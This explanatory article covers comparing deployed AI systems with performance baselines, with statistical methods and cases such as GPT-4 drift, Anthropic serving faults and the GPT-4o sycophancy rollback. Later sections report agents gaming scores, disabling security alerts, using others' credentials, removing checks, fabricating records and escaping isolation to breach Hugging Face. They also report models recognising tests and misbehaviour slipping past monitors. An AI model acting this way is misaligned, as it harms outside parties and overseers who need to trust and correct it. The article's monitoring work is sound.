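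Withdrawing the model is the safest response when the hospital can't find the cause and the model's mistakes could be severe. But if the model was working, patients lose its benefit. In the feedback example, switching off the warnings would eventually bring measured precision back to 64%, because nobody would be preventing the predicted deteriorations. As a result, 400 more patients in every 10,000 would deteriorate. The hospital should therefore look at patient outcomes as well as precision before it withdraws a model.

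After a repair, the hospital repeats both comparisons. If it has restored the original version, the score on the frozen test set should again match the recorded result exactly. If that score matches but live performance remains low, the repair has fixed only one of the causes.

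## How are baselines used for language models and AI agents?

Suppose the hospital also rents a language model from an outside provider to draft discharge letters. It can still compare live performance with a baseline, but the comparison is harder. There is no single correct letter, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding when a draft is good enough. The model may write a different letter each time it gets the same record, and doctors will ask it for things that nobody tested. The provider can also change the model, its standing instructions or the software that runs it without telling the hospital. The hospital can't check a hash of the model file because the file is on the provider's computers.

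In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give the variation in outputs as one reason why tests before release aren't enough. They also note that a standard benchmark tests a model by itself, while users use it as part of a larger system.

### A fixed task set and a fixed grader

For a language model, the frozen test set is a set of tasks. The hospital stores 500 old patient records and has the model draft a letter for each. A draft passes only if it names each current drug with the right dose, gives the follow-up date, and includes no diagnoses that aren't in the record. The pass rate before release is the baseline.

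The comparison is fair only if the hospital keeps everything around the model the same, including the instructions, the settings and the documents the model can consult. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores on a well-known programming benchmark, warns that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. A rise in scores at that date may come from the scaffold rather than the models.

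The grader must stay the same too. For program code, a grader can run tests. Letters need a human reader or a second language model, and either may become stricter over time. The hospital can measure this change by keeping the old drafts and grading them again. Suppose 400 of 500 drafts passed in January and 385 of 500 new drafts pass in June. If the June grader passes only 390 of the January drafts, then 10 of the 15 lost passes come from the grader. A grader can also be consistently wrong, so a doctor should read a sample of its decisions.

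The hospital should also find out how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Suppose the model always passes 350 of the tasks, always fails 50, and passes each of the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 80%, and only the 100 unstable tasks vary between runs, so the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500 = 1 percentage point

The formula for independent cases would give 1.8 points because it also includes the variation from drawing new tasks each time, so a control limit based on it would be too loose for a fixed set of tasks.

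### A paired comparison of two runs

Suppose the January and June runs compare as follows, with the same grader for both:

| | Passes in June | Fails in June |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in January | 370 | 30 |
| Failed in January | 20 | 80 |

The score has fallen from 80% to 78%. The 450 tasks with the same result in both runs don't show which run was better, so the evidence comes from the 50 that changed. If the model were equally good in both months, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

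z = (30 − 20) / √(30 + 20) ≈ 1.4

This is weak evidence, because an unchanged model would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. On average, the 100 unstable tasks alone would make 50 results differ between any two runs, 25 in each direction.

The same two-point fall would be much stronger evidence if 10 tasks had gone from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, because z would then be 3.2. The hospital therefore needs task-by-task results here too. It should also read the drafts that changed. If 25 of the 30 new failures leave out the follow-up date, the hospital has found a specific fault, whatever the value of z.

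Repeated runs also help. With one run per month, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.4 points. With ten runs per month, it falls to about 0.45 points, and a true two-point fall would be hard to miss, but the model has to write 10,000 drafts instead of 1,000. Doctors also have to review a random sample of live letters, because the stored records can't show how the model does on today's patients.

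### Scoring an agent's steps

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line. Naveed and colleagues point out that monitoring only the final response can miss endless loops, unnecessary tool calls and half-finished tasks. It can also miss unsafe actions that the agent took to reach a correct answer. They recommend monitoring the agent's steps as well as the outcome.

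The number of steps in a task strongly affects how often the agent completes it. If a task takes 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent completes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its tasks. If the success rate per step falls to 98%, it completes 36%. The completion rate on long tasks is therefore sensitive to small declines in the success rate per step, provided that the agent can't repair its mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, the same decline lowers completion only from about 95% to 90%. The number of failed steps in the log still doubles, so the hospital would notice the fault much sooner by checking the log.

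For an agent, the baseline record should include the number of steps, failed tool calls, running time and cost per task, along with any actions the agent had no permission to take. The hospital also has to start each run from the same conditions. If an agent books follow-up appointments, the hospital has to restore the appointment calendar to its original state before each run. Otherwise the appointments from the first run will make the second run harder.

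### ChatGPT in 2023: lost ability or a changed habit?

The best-known measurement of this kind is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. In the first version of the study, one task was to say whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers tested were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 answered about 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

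Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a test in which the right answer is always yes can't distinguish ability from a tendency to answer yes. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30, so that the models couldn't identify them as composite from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. In most cases, neither version did the arithmetic. The March version typically listed the possible divisors and then said, without testing them, that none divided the number.

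Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their revised results for GPT-4 can be broken down like this:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes classified correctly | 488 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| Composites classified correctly | 352 of 500 | 499 of 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and half of them were, so its accuracy was close to 50%. The March version scored about 84%, but a simple rule could match that. The composites were drawn from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5, so the rule would only need to call numbers with those endings composite and all others prime. The test therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4 was able to do more than follow such a rule, though this doesn't prove that it followed one.

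A second change is better established. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 wrote out steps in March but gave only its final answer in June, so its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. Asking for steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version omitted the steps, although they doubted that the steps had ever amounted to a real calculation.

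The grader caused a similar problem in the programming task. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the answers failed to run because the June version added text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. Among the other tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that require several facts, but fell from 86.6% to 82.1% on medical exam questions.

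Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that behaviour had changed but that the study didn't show a loss of capability. They add that either may harm users equally. For example, a program that expects bare code will break when the model starts to add explanations. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, since a new prompt or a more tolerant program can deal with a changed habit but can't restore a lost ability. Using a task set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, and trying a second wording of the prompt before concluding that the model has got worse, can help operators tell the two apart.

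### Faults that a provider found late

The changes of 2023 came with openly labelled new versions. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a different problem, because faults in its serving software made models worse that it hadn't meant to change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Fault | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, from 5 August | A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
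| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A misconfiguration gave high probability to words that should almost never appear | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Lost words, from late August | New code exposed an older fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The routing error became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the compiler fault until engineers removed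 the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The fault was hard to reproduce because its appearance could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, but growing user complaints led it to investigate in late August. It says its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

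A fixed task set could fail to detect the routing error. Suppose a task that normally passes 80% of the time passes only 60% of the time on a wrong server. With 0.8% of requests sent to a wrong server, the average score falls by 0.16 points, far less than the variation between two runs of 500 tasks. With 16%, it falls by 3.2 points. If Anthropic had run the tasks on a correctly configured test server, the score wouldn't have fallen at all. Recording which server handled each task would have helped more than adding tasks, because scores on the two groups of servers would have differed by the full 20 points.

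Anthropic's remedies fit this diagnosis. The company developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one. It also said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users have to trust Anthropic on this, which is one reason for outside checks.

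A second report followed in 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three unrelated changes between March and April each affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface other companies use to access the models. It had resolved all three by 20 April.

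A blog post by Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a change made on 26 March to speed up old sessions. The change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to happen at every turn after that, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive even though the models themselves were not at fault. Test tasks that each run in one uninterrupted session would never trigger this bug. To catch it, a tester would have to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue.

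Another change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer and the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. *Anthropic publishes Claude Code post‑mortem and issues fixes* (2026), a news summary, reports that this cut Claude Code's score on Anthropic's internal evaluations by 3%. If that means three percentage points, and the evaluation resembled the hospital's, with 500 tasks and 50 changed results, z would be 2.1. That is suggestive but below the usual three-sigma limit, so even a real loss of this size could be mistaken for noise in a single run.

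### Detecting a changed model from outside

A customer who can see only a model's answers could run a benchmark every day, but this is expensive. An independent tracker called DailyBench tested five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheaper approach is to check whether the answers have changed, without grading them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by applying the MMD test to text. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider's endpoint, the address at which customers reach it, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates

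similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but an answer from the copy and an answer from the endpoint agree at only 17. The result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. For two identical models, it would be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often the result is at least 6.

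The test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time across several kinds of alteration, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included hidden watermarks in the text and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% to test 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's openly available Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the original models, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One company's version of a Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the study, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

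A measured difference does not necessarily mean that performance has declined. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Passing the test also does not prove that an endpoint is genuine, because, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions, a pass covers only the prompts tested. That paper applied the method to "shadow" services, which claim to resell access to official models, and found answers that differed from those of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini.

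At a 1% false-alarm rate, hourly checks of an unchanged endpoint would raise about 88 false alarms a year. Frequent checks therefore need a stricter control limit, and they must also be much cheaper.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by sending a single letter, "x", and requesting a single token in reply. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, because servers handle requests in batches of different sizes and on different chips. The method therefore averages each token's value over several requests before and after, and takes the average gap over all n tokens:

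S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

In experiments with deliberately altered models, this method detected changes as small as one step of additional training. The table compares the cost of hourly checks, based on one OpenAI model's prices. AUC here measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones.

| Method | What the provider must return | AUC | Cost per year |
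|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Short answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | One token with probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The border-input result in the last row comes from a later experiment with more models, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows. Model Equality Testing did worse here than against quantization and watermarks because many of the alterations were tiny.

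Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They raised an alarm only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which should make false alarms rare. But nobody confirmed any of the changes, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown. Two providers didn't reply to the researchers' questions, and two others declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and always return the old values.

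Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the token itself. They use the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A model gives each possible token i a score z_i and chooses it with a probability proportional to

exp(z_i / temperature)

At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. The exception is a border input, a prompt for which two tokens tie for the highest score and the model picks each about half the time. If a small change in the model raises one of those two scores by 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 that token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. The same change would make no visible difference for a prompt where one token scores clearly higher than the rest.

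To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends five of them 50 times each to record a baseline, and three times each at every later check. A single prompt would be unreliable because three identical answers suggest a change, but they also occur 25% of the time when both tokens are still equally likely. The chance of this happening for all five prompts at once is about 0.1%.

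Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those in which the new pattern lasted at least four days. Together AI's public record of changes confirmed that, in one of the eight cases, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs for 78% of them.

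Both methods are best used to decide when to run the expensive task set. A new chip can trigger them as easily as a worse model can, and they can miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as one that makes the model stop sooner. They also test only the model, not the product around it. For example, the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning would not have changed the reply to "x".

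### When the task set stops working as a baseline

A task set can also become less useful over time. If a system passes nearly every task, the score reflects only its ability on easy tasks. Suppose a fault lowers the odds of success on every task by about 40%. The pass rate would fall from 50% to 38% on a task the system used to pass half the time, but only from 98% to 96.7% on a task it almost always passed. Easy tasks are still worth keeping because they reveal severe failures, but a baseline needs plenty of tasks that the system passes only some of the time.

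If the hardest remaining tasks are faulty, the score can stop rising well before 100%. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024, after human reviewers had tried to remove unsuitable problems. It withdrew its support in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

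Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore examined the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, which the audit didn't cover. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

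OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. This raises scores and makes faulty tests harder to interpret, since a model that remembers the original solution may pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

If the hospital reruns a benchmark on one unchanged system, a task that always fails does no harm. It adds no information and no false alarms, so 82 such tasks would just reduce the hospital's usable set to 418. Leaked answers are more dangerous because they can hide a decline when the provider releases a new version. If the new version writes worse letters but has memorized the stored ones, its score on the task set could rise while live performance falls.

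A customer of an outside provider is especially exposed to this problem, because every run sends the tasks to the provider. The hospital can ask for a contract that forbids training on them, keep the model answers and checklists on its own computers, and add new tasks regularly. When it adds tasks, it should run the old and new sets side by side at least once so that the new baseline can be compared with the old one. Even with new tasks, the results may not reflect how a model behaves in use, because some models, as Rao and colleagues note, have detected that they were being evaluated.

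## Which risks can grow while measured performance holds steady?

Comparing live performance with a baseline reveals a growing risk only if that risk also makes the system score worse. Two exceptions have already come up: a backdoor leaves the score alone until someone uses the trigger, and a cancer model's AUC can rise while more patients die. A rough formula shows where others come from:

expected harm = number of cases × error rate × average harm per error

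A performance metric measures only the error rate. If the hospital uses its model on twice as many patients, the model will miss twice as many who deteriorate. If nurses come to rely on the warnings and check the other patients less often, each missed patient comes to more harm. Accuracy stays at 93.5% in both cases. The users can also change, and participants in the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues pointed out that the stakes depend on whether children, old people in care or doctors are using a system. Some harm also comes from cases that nobody would score as errors.

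### A small group can disappear in the average

Suppose the hospital model's accuracy falls from 93.5% to 73.5% for the 5% of patients who come from nursing homes. Overall accuracy falls by one point, to 92.5%. That drop is within the normal variation of a 500-patient window, and only about one window in 40 would cross the control limit.

A separate limit for the group works much better, as in the earlier example of patients with a rare kidney disease. Each window includes about 25 nursing-home patients, and the three-sigma limit amounts to an alarm when the model gets six or more of them wrong. That happens in about two-thirds of windows after the fall, compared with one in 220 before it. But smaller falls take far longer to detect, because the hospital has to wait for enough patients from the group:

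| Fall in the group's accuracy | Group patients needed to catch it 80% of the time | All patients, if the group is 5% | Time at 500 patients a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 30 | about 600 | 5 weeks |
| 10 points | about 110 | about 2,200 | 4 months |
| 5 points | about 400 | about 8,100 | 16 months |

Dividing patients into smaller groups makes the wait longer. Four age bands, two sexes and five wards give 40 groups, with an average of 12 or 13 patients each per window. The hospital therefore has to choose a few groups in advance, and it can save time by labelling every case from a small group and only a sample of the rest. Groups with little training data are good candidates. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note that training datasets often under-represent certain populations, and that many organisations track basic technical metrics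 but don't watch for growing bias.

Subgroup monitoring can also leave an old unfairness in place. If accuracy for nursing-home patients was only 80% at release and is still 80%, no alarm goes off. To find this problem, the hospital has to compare each group with the others as well as with its own past performance.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after it began the release. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

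OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations before release, which covered areas such as mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given that version with those of other users. The safety evaluations dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

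It finished the release on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had made the model more sycophantic when combined. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so an answer that pleased people without helping them could do well in both training and testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

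The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had found that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The same flattering answer could therefore do more harm than before, and mathematics and programming scores would not measure that added harm.

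### When the monitored number becomes a target

The thumbs-up ratings are an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistic tends to stop tracking quality once people use it as a target. Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get.

The hospital could run into Goodhart's law without anyone cheating. Suppose a manager has a target for sensitivity and lowers the warning threshold:

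| Per 10,000 patients | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 88% |
| Correct warnings | 800 | 880 |
| False warnings | 450 | 1,350 |
| Share of warnings that nurses answer in time | 90% | 75% |
| Deteriorating patients who get help in time | 720 | 660 |

Sensitivity has risen by eight points, but 60 fewer patients get help in time because the nurses have more false alarms to deal with. The hospital would notice this if it also tracked precision and response times. A second metric makes this kind of distortion harder, though a manager under enough pressure can still leave out patients who would make the results look worse.

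AI agents can also try to raise their score instead of doing what the task requires. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often models did this. Across 25 test scenarios, the share ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to establish how often this happens in ordinary work, but for a model near the top of that range, a higher pass rate could easily mean more gaming.

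### Success at the wrong task

A more capable system can do more damage when it pursues the wrong goal or uses the wrong means. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts. OpenAI's audits also found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, or fabricated records without telling the user. A grader that checked only whether the agent had finished the task could have passed all of these cases.

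In the most serious public example so far, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their score.

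Someone watching only that score would have had no reason to intervene. The score measured whether the agents solved their tasks, and an intrusion into another company's systems did not affect it.

### Misuse by users

A system may be working as designed when someone uses it to cause harm. A language model that writes persuasive letters will write them for a fraudster as well as a charity, and a grader would give both letters full marks.

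Misuse can also grow without any change in the model. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests a day and its model refuses 99% of them, so it helps with about one. If word spreads among criminals and harmful requests rise to 1,000 a day, the model helps with about ten, though its refusal rate is still 99%. To detect this growth, the operator has to track the number of harmful requests and harmful answers as well as the refusal rate.

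Harmful requests are difficult to count because the same question about a security flaw might come from an engineer or an attacker. Rao and colleagues cite research that analysed conversations but could not determine what users intended, and workshop participants said that many organisations don't monitor for violations of their own terms of service. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an Anthropic paper of November 2026 warned that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. A user can spread a harmful request over several messages, and a model may answer the first one properly but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

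### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested and may behave differently because of it. The baseline then shows how the model behaves in tests, which may not be how it behaves in use.

According to Infobae, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a study in November 2026 that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although many people fear that models behave well only while being tested. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

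Success seems to have depended most on how the models interpreted the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings. That fell to 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material a model reads), presumably because they took the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched real ones and that six models are a small sample.

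A gap between test and live performance makes the baseline less useful even when the model does better in use. Suppose a model respects warnings 75% of the time in use but only 50% of the time in the test. If the operator adopts 50% as the baseline, live performance can fall by 25 percentage points before it reaches the baseline.

Other evidence suggests that a model can behave worse when it is less aware of being tested. Ivanov cites an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests). When researchers suppressed one of the model's internal signals for being in a test, misaligned behaviour (conduct that conflicts with its developer's intentions) increased moderately. Suppressing random signals had much less effect, so the disturbance itself probably doesn't explain the increase. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8,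 Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be only modest. The size and even the direction of the effect seem to depend on the model and the test.

Models are increasingly aware of being tested. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

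A model's ability to recognise tests affects some comparisons more than others. Rerunning a frozen test set on an unchanged model is still a fair check for tampering or software faults, because the model should be equally likely to recognise the test both times. Comparing two versions is riskier, because OpenAI found that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models could look artificial to the next. A new version may therefore score differently on a safety test only because it recognises the test more often.

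More realistic tests help, but inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal a test even when the simulation is based on real conversations. Counting how often a model mentions being tested also helps, although Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it was aware of being tested. A baseline from live use avoids most of the problem, but it still assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues list deception in which a model changes its behavior when it detects monitoring as a barrier to security monitoring.

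### Baselines for safety metrics

Defenders of the method can reply that most of these examples show a poor choice of metric, not a flaw in the comparison. If OpenAI had stored 500 conversations in which a user was plainly wrong, and scored how often the old and new versions of GPT-4o agreed with the user, it might well have caught the sycophancy before release. An operator can also record baselines for helping with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, unauthorised actions and incidents.

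Developers already do much of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on how safely the models handle harmful requests and how often they refuse legitimate ones. The second measure is needed because a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also built a test in response to the Hugging Face incident. In that test, Sol, running without its public-use safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

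These baselines reveal known risks and help most when a new version brings back an old fault. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses fixed safety tests to find such regressions, but that the tests cover only known risks and selected environments. A harm that nobody has thought to measure has no baseline. OpenAI added the sycophancy tests to its release process only after the withdrawal, and the test of unauthorised targets came only after the intrusion.

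The rate of rare incidents can also double without triggering an alarm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' systems. That is about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6. If Anthropic used those three incidents as a baseline and wanted a false-alarm rate no higher than that of a three-sigma limit, it would need to set the alarm at ten incidents in the next 141,006 runs. If the true rate doubled, there would be only about an 8% chance of reaching that threshold. Because these incidents are so rare and serious, it makes more sense to investigate each one than to wait for the rate to change. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine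 the most serious ones in depth.

Even if a model never exceeded its authority in 100 independent trials, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A recorded incident rate also depends on the share of incidents the monitor detects. Suppose agents take 20 unauthorised actions in one quarter and the monitor detects 60% of them. In the next quarter they take 30, and it detects 30%. The recorded number falls from 12 to 9, although the real number has risen by half. This matters for Astra because OpenAI reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour being harder to detect, although Astra was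 also better at respecting limits in OpenAI's other tests.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model chiefly responsible and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent as training went on. A baseline for either rate might have given early warning, but OpenAI found these trends with a monitor it had improved using hindsight. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no such monitor was running on those evaluations.

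Safety scores can also be hard to compare over time. OpenAI advises against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search its models for harmful failures that no test covers yet. The results of these audits depend on the agents' access and resources and don't show how often a failure occurs in real use, so they can't provide a baseline rate. However, the operator can add the failures to the frozen test set as new cases and run them on every later version.

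## What do standards and regulators ask for?

US agencies and the European Union ask organisations to check how AI systems perform after release, but they generally let developers or users decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Most of the US guidance is voluntary. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will be binding but don't apply yet.

### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends practices for organisations that build or use AI in any field. One recommendation, MEASURE 2.4, is to monitor the behaviour of a system and its components in production. A companion Playbook suggests how to do this. NIST describes both documents as voluntary.

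NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on measurement, opens its suggestions under MEASURE 2.4 with a baseline comparison, in which organisations record how metrics in production differ from the same metrics in pre-deployment tests. NIST also suggests using control limits and confidence intervals to find anomalies, and statistical tests or expert judgement to detect changes in inputs and outputs. It advises organisations to check outputs against new ground truth as it becomes available, and to set up alerts for when live data or predictions depart from the test results.

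The Playbook contains no numbers for any of this. Under other items, NIST suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for performance and plan what to do when a system exceeds them. It also suggests they ask how much drift from the baseline they can accept and how often they should check. Possible responses to an alert include human review, a warning to users and a log of what happened. The hospital would have to set the details itself, for instance that a named doctor must review the model within two days if monthly sensitivity is 66% or lower.

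NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

### Why organisations find it hard to follow

Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggle with these details. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap (a subject that has had too little attention) and detecting degradation and drift as a barrier (a known obstacle to good monitoring). Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and said that organisations need thresholds that trigger a review or a correction. Some didn't know what they were supposed to do after finding an anomaly.

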